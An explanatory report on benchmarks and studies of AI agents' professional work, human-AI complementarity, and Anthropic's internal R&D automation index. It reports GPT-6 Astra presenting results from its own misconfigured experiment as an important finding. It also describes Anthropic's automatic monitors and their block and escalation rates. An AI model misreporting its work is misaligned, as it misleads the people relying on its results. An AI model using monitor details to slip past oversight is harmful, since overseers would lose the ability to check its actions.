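OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop and web applications. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (*OSWorld2.0*, 2026) created it because earlier tests of computer use were too short and simple to show where leading agents fail. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, it has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Weighted checkpoints determine the score, and the only human comparison is the time a person needs for the tasks.

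The checkpoints allow two kinds of score: the share of tasks the agent completes in full, and a score that gives partial credit. An agent that passes nine of ten equal checkpoints on every task scores 90% with partial credit and 0% on full completion. In the original results, one agent had a partial score of 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%. OpenAI later reported the 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes. These figures can't be read as a single trend, because the benchmark version changed between them and the scoring rule may have changed too.

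According to *OSWorld2.0*, agents usually failed because they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they could have asked the user, or did not check their work. They seldom had trouble with clicking, typing or code. They did worst on tasks that required finding information not visible on the screen. Ivanov and colleagues saw much the same faults in their fictional company, and even an agent that programs well can have them.

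*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Lu et al., 2026) covers a wider range of occupations. More than 300 experts contributed over 1,500 tasks from 55 industries, and each task is a project that an expert has already delivered. The agent gets the task and a real computer, and works without step-by-step instructions. A program then grades the files the agent leaves, without human judges (Snorkel AI, *Agents' Last Exam*, 2026). The experts' finished projects show that people can do the tasks, but the test gives no human score to compare with the AI's.

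Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 38.2% of tasks passed, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 34.2%. With partial credit, their scores are 63.2% and 59.3%. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later finished 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, but the two models did not attempt the same number of tasks. The test's tasks vary widely in difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 41.5% of tasks in the easiest tier, which the test's designers expected agents to manage soon, and 4.5% in the hardest.

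The gap between passes and partial credit matters at work. If an agent gets most of a tax return right, somebody still has to find the mistake before the return is filed, and may have to redo much of the work to find it.

### Comparing progress on code with progress elsewhere

A model's scores on different benchmarks depend partly on how hard each test is, so comparing them does not settle whether the checkability view is right. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5 got 82% on Terminal-Bench but only 25.2% on the command-line version of Agents' Last Exam. Together with its 13% on OSWorld 2.0 and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, these scores suggest that it can program but do little else, as the checkability view would predict. GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest the opposite, with 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Its programming score is lower because Terminal-Bench 4.0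 is a harder test, not because OpenAI made the newer model worse at programming.

Raw percentages also depend on whether a test gives partial credit and how good the work has to be to pass. Comparing older and newer models on the same test avoids part of this problem. The table shows five such comparisons, and its last column shows how much the gap to a perfect score changed. For example, an improvement from 80% to 90% cuts the gap by half.

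| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Gain in points | Change in distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | Opus 5.5: 62.3% | Fable 5.2: 69.9% | 7.6 | −20% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 65.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% | 6.9 | −20% |
| Remote Labor Index | Opus 4.8: 8.3% | Fable 5: 15.8% | 7.5 | −8% |
| GDPval, Mercor's version | Opus 4.8: 58.9% | Fable 5: 65.3% | 6.4 | −16% |
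| GDPval, original tasks | Opus 4.8: 84.5% | Fable 5: 78.6% | −5.9 | +38% |

Four of the five gains are almost the same in points. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index nearly doubled, which is the fastest progress by ratio, but the gain is the smallest of those four relative to the room left for improvement. On GDPval, the direction of change depends on the set of tasks used. The models in the programming row also differ from those in the other rows. The figures show that models have improved at work outside programming, but they can't establish that models are improving at the same rate there as in programming.

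Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports similar results for the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's combined index. It also leads the company's test of scientific research workflows and an early test of planning and acting in the physical world, where it scored 79 to Fable 5.2's 75. The testers are adding harder robotics tasks, which will lower future percentage scores even if the models stay the same.

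### Whether longer work is harder

METR's time horizon offers one way around incomparable percentages. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%.

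For example, an agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a steepness of 0.6 would succeed about 86% of the time on a one-hour task. Halving 8 hours three times gives one hour, so the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−3 × 0.6)). The same agent would succeed about 65% of the time on a four-hour task and 23% of the time on a 32-hour one. To be 80% sure of success, its user would have to keep to tasks of about 1.6 hours, so an "eight-hour horizon" doesn't mean that the agent can be left alone for a working day.

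METR's estimates have risen so far that it is running short of hard tasks. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. To measure a model accurately, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and Opus 4.6 failed few of the existing ones. Stronger models are even harder to measure, and timing people on tasks that last several weeks is slow and expensive.

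The other limit matters directly for judging whether AI can do more than program. METR's tasks are mostly technical and suited to automatic scoring, and the curve depends on longer tasks being harder. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the freelance projects and found that the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so there is none to report when success does not fall with length.

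*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reached a similar result with a much larger sample. The study took more than 6,000 tasks that are at least partly text-based from O\*NET, the American government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and tested 41 language models on over 12,000 examples of them. People with experience of the work gave more than 17,000 ratings of whether an answer met a minimal standard for use without edits. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in late 2025.

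The paper's title refers to two ways in which AI could take over work. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, a rise in the time horizon takes agents from mostly failing to mostly completing a whole class of tasks in a short time, like a crashing wave. If success falls slowly, ability rises a little at a time on all tasks, like a tide. The workers' ratings fit the tide, because success fell only slowly with task length. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, across tasks from five minutes to 24 hours. If that rate held, the 35% failure rate on three- to four-hour tasks would drop to about 17% during 2028.

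A flat curve also makes the time horizon almost useless as a number. For illustration, if *b* is 0.1 and a model succeeds on 65% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is about 290 hours. With a 60% success rate, it would be about 66 hours. A five-point drop, which could easily come from stricter raters, would cut the horizon by more than three-quarters.

The 65% in this study is consistent with the 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index because the two use different standards. A minimally acceptable text answer is much easier to produce than a finished 3D model that matches a paid professional's. The workers also rated AI models released before the strongest current ones. The lower standard may be the relevant one for a shop owner who needs a serviceable job advertisement.

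### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested AI agents against the standard it sets for its own staff. In an early version, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave agents some of his regular work tasks, and they failed them all. In October 2026, Epoch AI expanded this into 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each of six models got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

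In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used a list of requirements that Epoch AI would apply to a person's work. The best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since the requirements they met may have been the easier ones.

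One of the failures came from a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. The code ran and produced data, but a competent researcher would have wondered why so many answers were missing. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a graphic too crowded to read, while the human designer drew a simple chart.

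Models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. Because the same employer set the requirements for both kinds of work, this is fairer evidence of a gap than scores from two unrelated tests. However, the sample was small and came from one organisation, and the people who wrote the requirements were judging models that might replace them.

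In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both of the stronger November models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks. None of them met the standard for an employee either, although the two November models have the highest scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. However, the test gets harder as AI improves, because the average leaves out tasks that agents have mastered. Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

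### What the tests leave out

In all four large tests, someone has already decided what is needed, such as a freelance client who wrote a brief or an expert who turned a finished project into a task with a definite end. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems to become more useful in practice as their scores on these tests rise, but they argue that the tasks are so self-contained that even a very high score would not mean AI could take over a profession.

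Real requests are often vague. A manager who asks for "something on last quarter's sales" may want a chart for the board or an explanation for a worried supplier, and may not know which until they see a draft. Users' reports suggest that the newest models can still be poor at working out what a user wants. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the pair as a new standard for professional work. But Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which collects reactions to the release, finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted. Every, a company with a team of 30, tried Astra on its own work and found it a step back for writing. In programming, it stopped too early when asked to build a whole product. Some users got excellent results by giving it narrow assignments or having another model supervise it. These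 are impressions rather than measurements, and several mathematicians and researchers among the users were delighted. Still, the reports suggest that a model can get better at solving hard problems without getting better at understanding requests, which a test with a precise brief would not detect.

The tests also give an agent one project at a time. An office worker has several, and has to decide which can wait when deadlines conflict or a client changes an order. An agent that does each of five projects well in isolation might still spend the week on the least important one. Simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench are closer to office work in this respect, because the agent has to manage many tasks over a long period.

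These tests almost entirely leave out other people. On the Remote Labor Index, the agent never has to wait for a colleague to send figures it needs, or revise a draft because a client has changed their mind. Professional work often passes from one person to another, so a spreadsheet with the right totals may be of little use if the accountant who receives it can't follow how they were calculated. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that, with gaps that are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. The definition deliberately excludes dealing with people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

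### Whether the skill is confined to code

Current AI systems can do useful professional work besides programming, so the strongest version of the claim, that they can program and do little else, is wrong. Agents matched paid freelancers on 38 projects, most of them in fields where the client wanted something other than a program, and experienced workers found about two-thirds of models' written answers to half-day tasks good enough to use. AI systems often did the work by programming. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic models in Claude Code and OpenAI models in Codex, both sold as tools for programmers, and added the ability to operate a screen. This supports the generalist argument that an agent built for code can do other work through software.

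A weaker claim, that agents are better at programming than at most other work, fits Epoch AI's results and may well be true. The idea that checkable rewards explain this gap fits the evidence less well. Agents' Last Exam consists entirely of work that a program can grade, and the best agent on its leaderboard still fails more than 60% of it. On the freelance projects, agents did better at some of the digital art, which has no right answer, than at transcribing music, which has a fairly definite one. Training might explain this if developers had trained their models on digital art and neglected music transcription, since checkable work only helps a model that trains on it.

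Epoch AI's results are also consistent with the human-direction view. Its well-defined tasks were easier to check, but a person had also already made most of the decisions in them. GPT-6 Astra's experiment with the missing answers could reflect poor judgment about which results to trust, or a lack of practice in work where no error message appears.

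## Whether people do better with an AI's advice

An AI agent might still be a good adviser even if Epoch AI would send back its work. GPT-6 Astra misread the missing answers in its own experiment, but a researcher who had only asked for its opinion could have spotted the mistake and used the rest of the advice. Because a person still makes the decision, the value of advice depends on the quality of the AI's judgment and on what the person does with the advice.

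### Uplift and complementarity

Researchers measure an AI's help in two ways. Uplift is the difference between people who have the AI and similar people who don't. Complementarity is the difference between people who have the AI and the better of two alternatives, people alone or the AI alone. If *P* is the score of people alone, *A* the score of the AI alone and *C* the score of the two together, then:

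uplift = *C* − *P*

complementarity = *C* − max(*P*, *A*)

Suppose a shop owner has to decide whether to stock each of 100 products. Alone, the owner would get 60 decisions right and the AI would get 80. Both are right about 50 products and both are wrong about 10, so they disagree about the other 40. The AI is right in 30 of those disagreements and the owner in 10. If the owner considers the AI's advice but does no better than a coin toss when they disagree, the owner can expect to get 20 of those 40 right, for a total of 70. The uplift is 10, because the owner alone would have got 60 right. The complementarity is −10, because handing all 100 decisions to the AI would have got 80 right.

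To beat the AI, the owner has to settle more than 30 of the 40 disagreements correctly, which means recognising many of the cases where the AI is wrong. An owner who settled all 40 correctly would reach 90.

Losses of this kind are common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text. Most of those systems were much weaker than today's, but a stronger AI makes it harder for a person to add anything, because the person has to be right in more of their disagreements with it.

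An employer deciding whether to buy an AI for the staff needs to know the uplift. Complementarity is relevant to whether the staff should keep making the decisions it advises on at all, but only as far as results are concerned.

### Two rounds with a robot dog

Anthropic has tested both people using its AI and the AI alone on much the same task. Its report *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first test, held in August 2025. Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude (Opus 4.1).

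The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get used to it. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read data from its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball on its own. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

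Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some online instructions are wrong. The team without Claude believed one of the wrong claims, gave up on the easiest method too early, and had still not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the measured gap between the teams is probably smaller than it would have been without the hint.

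Claude's team was slower at writing the steering program and plotting the robot's position. Its steering program was better, though, with live video where the other team had only occasional still pictures. The plotting delay was less excusable, because the team had a nearly correct solution with the coordinates flipped, but switched to another member's approach and failed with it before returning to fix the first. Claude also didn't prevent an arithmetic mistake. The team told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser caught it in time.

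In June 2026 Anthropic repeated most of the tasks without a human team. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes three trials in which Opus 4.7 worked alone in Claude Code. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The table compares the results on the four tasks that both human teams had finished.

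| Who did the work | When | Total time on the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four people without AI | August 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Four people with Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Opus 4.1 alone | Before the August 2025 round | Got stuck connecting to the robot |
| Opus 4.7 alone | June 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| People with Opus 4.7 | Not tested | – |

The first two rows show an uplift of 180 minutes, or half the time. Together with the third row, they also suggest complementarity, since the people and Opus 4.1 did better together than either did alone. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the teams, because Anthropic tried Opus 4.1 alone only as an informal check.

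Ten months later, a newer model, Opus 4.7, working alone was almost 19 times as fast as the team that had the older model's help. To show complementarity in speed, people working with Opus 4.7 would have to finish all four tasks in under ten minutes, and just reading and discussing its suggestions could take longer. The uplift could still be very large, because people who let Opus 4.7 do the work would save almost six hours.

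Opus 4.7 could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but with too little control to bring it back. People using a controller could do it after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers also wrote a program that fetched the ball without a person steering. So on the whole job, a person steering with a program written by Opus 4.7 might well do better than either alone. Ilie and colleagues confirmed that the Opus 4.7 program worked but did not time anyone retrieving the ball with it.

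Project Fetch involved two teams on one day, so one quick or unlucky person could have changed the result a lot. All eight participants worked for Anthropic and used Claude daily. The four who had to work without it said this felt strange, and some thought their coding skills had declined. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people who are new to AI. The second round used a different model and also removed the people, so it can't show how much faster the 2025 team would have been if its members had left the work to Claude.

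Much of Claude's help was also labour rather than advice. The team with Claude produced 10,309 lines of code, about nine times as many as the other team, and could see at once whether the robot moved. A team can't immediately check advice on which premises to rent, and the quality of that advice depends on judgment.

### How good the adviser's judgment is

Most tests of an AI's judgment are in the field of research, where AI companies have a direct interest in the answer and plenty of experts to compare the AI with. These tests measure whether the AI would choose well, which is necessary for good advice, but they don't show that anyone would benefit from that advice.

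Anthropic tested its models on choosing the next step in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It identified 129 moments in real sessions from January to March 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better. Proposals from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

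The researchers had gone wrong in all of these cases, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgment than they do. Anthropic chose the cases to compare models with one another. It also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and in those the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that a Claude judge does not simply favour Claude's ideas.

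The two figures also allow a rough estimate of when the model would be the better guide overall. If a share *s* of all moments were detours and the rest were strong moves, the model would win 0.64*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) of the time. That exceeds one half only if detours make up more than about 68% of moments. Real sessions also contain many moments that are neither. Someone asking for advice faces the same difficulty as the shop owner. The model's suggestion is usually better when the researcher is about to go wrong and usually worse otherwise, but the researcher can't tell at the time which case applies.

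Choices between whole projects are harder to score because the rejected project may never be carried out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' opinions instead of results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Four experienced safety researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which a researcher was strongly confident in their preference after the discussion.

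The best model, Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the experts 77% of the time, and a stricter method, usable on only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

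One reason for caution is that the models had no equivalent of the discussion that had improved the researchers' judgments. The researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time before the discussion and 68% after it, when counting only strong-confidence preferences. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it and too little to whether the project was good.

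A more basic limit is that the experts could be wrong. A model that disagrees with them might have poor judgment or might have noticed something they missed, but both are marked as errors when answers are scored against expert opinion.

### Judgment scored by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring decisions by their results. It set eight AI research tasks, such as choosing the text to train a model on. The AI being tested described an experiment, a fixed coding agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 (a processor widely used to train AI), and the AI used the results to decide what to try next. The AI could use up to 40 hours of processor time. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same rules, and the best human result was the standard to beat. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind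 and the University of Oxford.

The main measure is the number of processor hours the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the number the AI needed. A ratio of 2 means the AI needed half as many hours. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, and the expert's time accounted for most of the difference.

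By this measure, the best models' efficiency at reaching a good answer has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Opus 5's results show how much an AI's apparent judgment depends on the test. It scored near chance on *TASTE*, but on four tasks from Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal it did about as well as the best human expert, with a ratio of 1.12. In *TASTE*, a model has to choose before anyone has tried the options, while in TasteVal it can guess, see a score, and guess again. The checkability view predicts this kind of difference, and Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of the explanation by hiding the scoring method on those four tasks. Opus 5's ratio fell to 0.54. The ratio for Opus 4.5, an older model, fell by a similar proportion, from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks,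 neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never faced the harder version, so comparing the models with them is unfair to the models.

The records of the runs show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had little basis for knowing which improvements were real. Results vary by luck from one run to the next. The best human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Similarly, a shop owner who changes the window display and sells 4% more that week has little basis for knowing whether the display helped. An adviser that announces a success may persuade the owner to keep a change that did nothing.

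An adviser also has to predict what will happen if someone follows a suggestion. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. The simplest forecast, that the next score will equal the last one, had an average error of 0.608 on their scale. Random variation alone accounts for an error of at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two errors. At the current pace, they would close 90% of it around October 2030.

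### Choosing the question

In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the problem. Two tests from November 2026 cover that choice, and at first sight their results seem to conflict.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than that scientist had, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is close to the human-direction view's prediction that AI will be strong on method and weaker on aims.

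*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and compared these with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models found the broad directions and often the same tasks and methods, but seldom the concrete approach or plan. In blind comparisons by experts, the AI proposals trailed the papers most in their expected chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were probably not good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

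The two results are compatible because the studies used different standards for a good question. In *IdeaTaste*, a model does well if it arrives at questions that many researchers are already working on, which a careful reader of last year's papers can often do. Hall and Myers asked for a better question than a leading scholar's. An adviser could easily pass the first test and fail the second. A shop owner who asked such an adviser what to sell next year would hear what other shops are about to sell, which is useful but not much of an advantage.

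*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a test built from points in long tasks where an agent had to choose between two directions and the record showed which turned out better. A model trained on such judgments chose better on tasks it had not seen. When it advised a second agent, that agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. The adviser did none of the work, so the gain came from the advice. But the second agent was also a program, and people may misunderstand a recommendation, distrust it, or lack the money to follow it.

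### Trials with business owners and staff

Field trials with people have had much less even results. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. The researchers gave some owners, chosen at random, an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. They then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

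On average, the mentor made no difference, but owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start did a little over 15% better with it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups used the mentor. Judging by the messages, the struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems, although the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the results.

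An owner with a failing shop may have no cheap way to test a suggestion and less experience to help them reject a bad one. In the earlier example, such an owner would settle more of the disagreements wrongly. If so, a better model would help the weaker owners most, because it would give them less bad advice to reject. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 8% loss may no longer hold. The trial still shows that advice can harm some owners even when the average result doesn't reveal it.

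In a call centre, by contrast, the less skilled workers gained most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became both faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster and slightly worse. The company did not assign access at random, so the evidence is somewhat less secure than a randomised trial's.

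The difference between the two jobs probably explains much of the contrast. Thousands of customers had asked the same support questions before, so the assistant could suggest replies that good workers had given, and a new worker only had to copy them. A struggling business in Kenya has its own debts, customers and location, and there are no proven answers for the assistant to pass on. The most skilled support workers had little to learn from replies modelled on work like their own, and could do worse by accepting them.

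For teams, the most relevant trial took place at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, had 776 professionals work on real product-development problems for a day. They assigned people at random to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair joined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Compared with people working alone without AI:

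- pairs without AI did better by 0.24 standard deviations;
- individuals with AI did better by 0.37;
- pairs with AI did better by 0.39.

A gain of 0.37 would move an average solution to about the 64th percentile. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a second person to the AI barely raised average quality. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce solutions in the top tenth.

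The AI also seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have. Technical staff working without it tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both proposed a mixture when they had the AI. The trial shows clear uplift on work that no program can score, which counts against a strict form of the checkability view. It can't establish complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. Such a group would also have been useful for measuring how much the first person added, since the second added so little.

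### What people ask for

People can benefit from an AI's judgment only if they ask for it, and for a while few did. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq et al., 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts had to decide whether suspicious network activity was an attack. They mostly asked the model to explain an unfamiliar command or improve the wording of a report, usually in one to three exchanges. They used the model for evidence but drew the conclusions themselves, and asked for a recommendation in only 4% of queries.

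This may have been sensible with a model of that generation, and an analyst who has to answer for a missed attack has good reason to keep making the decisions. As a result, though, a study of such a workplace would find gains from faster reading and writing but would show almost nothing about the quality of the model's advice.

Asking the AI can also replace asking colleagues. In Project Fetch, members of the team with Claude worked mainly with their own copies of the model and pursued separate approaches in parallel. The team without Claude asked 44% more questions and spent longer planning together, although it expressed confusion twice as often. People on both teams guessed that the members without Claude would do better in a quiz on the software they had used. Anthropic describes the four people with Claude as having in effect become a team of eight, but no copy of Claude helped divide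 the work or share what each member had already solved. Anthropic built Claude to work with one person at a time, a design choice it says it could change.

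## How laboratories measure the work their AI systems lead

Anthropic uses Claude for work that takes much longer than the one-day robot dog task. The company says Claude now leads 26% of its AI research and development (R&D), the work of building new models. OpenAI publishes similar measurements of its own agents. These figures are the largest body of evidence on whether an agent can lead a task, though most come from companies that sell agents.

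### Epoch AI's task list

Economists usually track automation by splitting jobs into tasks, often with the O\*NET catalogue. Epoch AI found O\*NET's entry for computer scientists too vague to be useful. The first task it lists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty tasks, based on earlier research and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing studies and systems, building code and datasets, running training and other large jobs, analysing the results, and communicating them. The "run" category, for example, includes watching a training run for problems, keeping the hardware working, and keeping the service that customers use stable. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate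 its parts at very different times. It split tasks that require taste especially finely, because people disagree about how well AI does them.

Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on this scale:

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
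| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | "doing large chunks under close human direction" | "still makes calls and stitches things together" |
| 4 | Leads | "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task, "end to end" | "little or no human involvement" |

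At level 4, Claude could lead a task without leading any people. For example, an engineer might ask Claude to find out why a training run crashed, redirect Claude once and accept its repair.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that a list based on human jobs may become misleading as AI takes over more of the work. For example, researchers write memos to tell one another what they have found, but agents may not need to. A laboratory could then stop writing memos even if AI had not learned to write good ones.

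### From work records to 26%

In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company used this scale to build what it calls the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic took a sample of its internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents, and drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from them.
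2. It arranged these tasks in a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task.
3. Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task and how much of it AI does.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as grader, gave each one a level from 0 to 5.

In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4 on the index, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Roughly two-thirds was therefore at level 3, where Claude does large parts of the work while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, to reach level 5 Claude would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person.

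The scale does not specify how closely a person must supervise at level 4, and at Anthropic nobody could read everything the agents do. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions that agents made that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour. Whoever asked for the work has to judge its quality, and may do so by testing it for a day or by skimming the agent's summary.

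### How far off the 26% could be

Claude did most of the rating, so the 26% is partly Claude's opinion of its own role. A simple formula shows how rating errors would affect it. Let *t* be the true share of work that Claude leads, *c* the share of that work that the raters recognise, and *f* the share of all other work that they wrongly mark as led. Then:

reading = *ct* + *f*(1 − *t*)

Suppose, using invented error rates, that the raters catch 80% of the work Claude truly leads and wrongly mark 10% of the rest as led by Claude. If they measure a share of 26%, the true share is about 23%. The two figures are close because the missed work and the wrongly marked work almost cancel out, but about 30% of the work marked as led would be mislabelled. If the raters wrongly marked 20% of the rest, the true share would be only 10%.

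The February figure limits how common these errors could have been. If raters had wrongly marked 10% of the work Claude didn't lead, the figure would have been at least 10%, even if Claude had led nothing. It was below 1%, so if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, false marks must have been very rare in February. If the rate of false marks was still 1% in August and raters still caught 80% of the work Claude led, the true share in August would have been about 32%, higher than Anthropic's figure.

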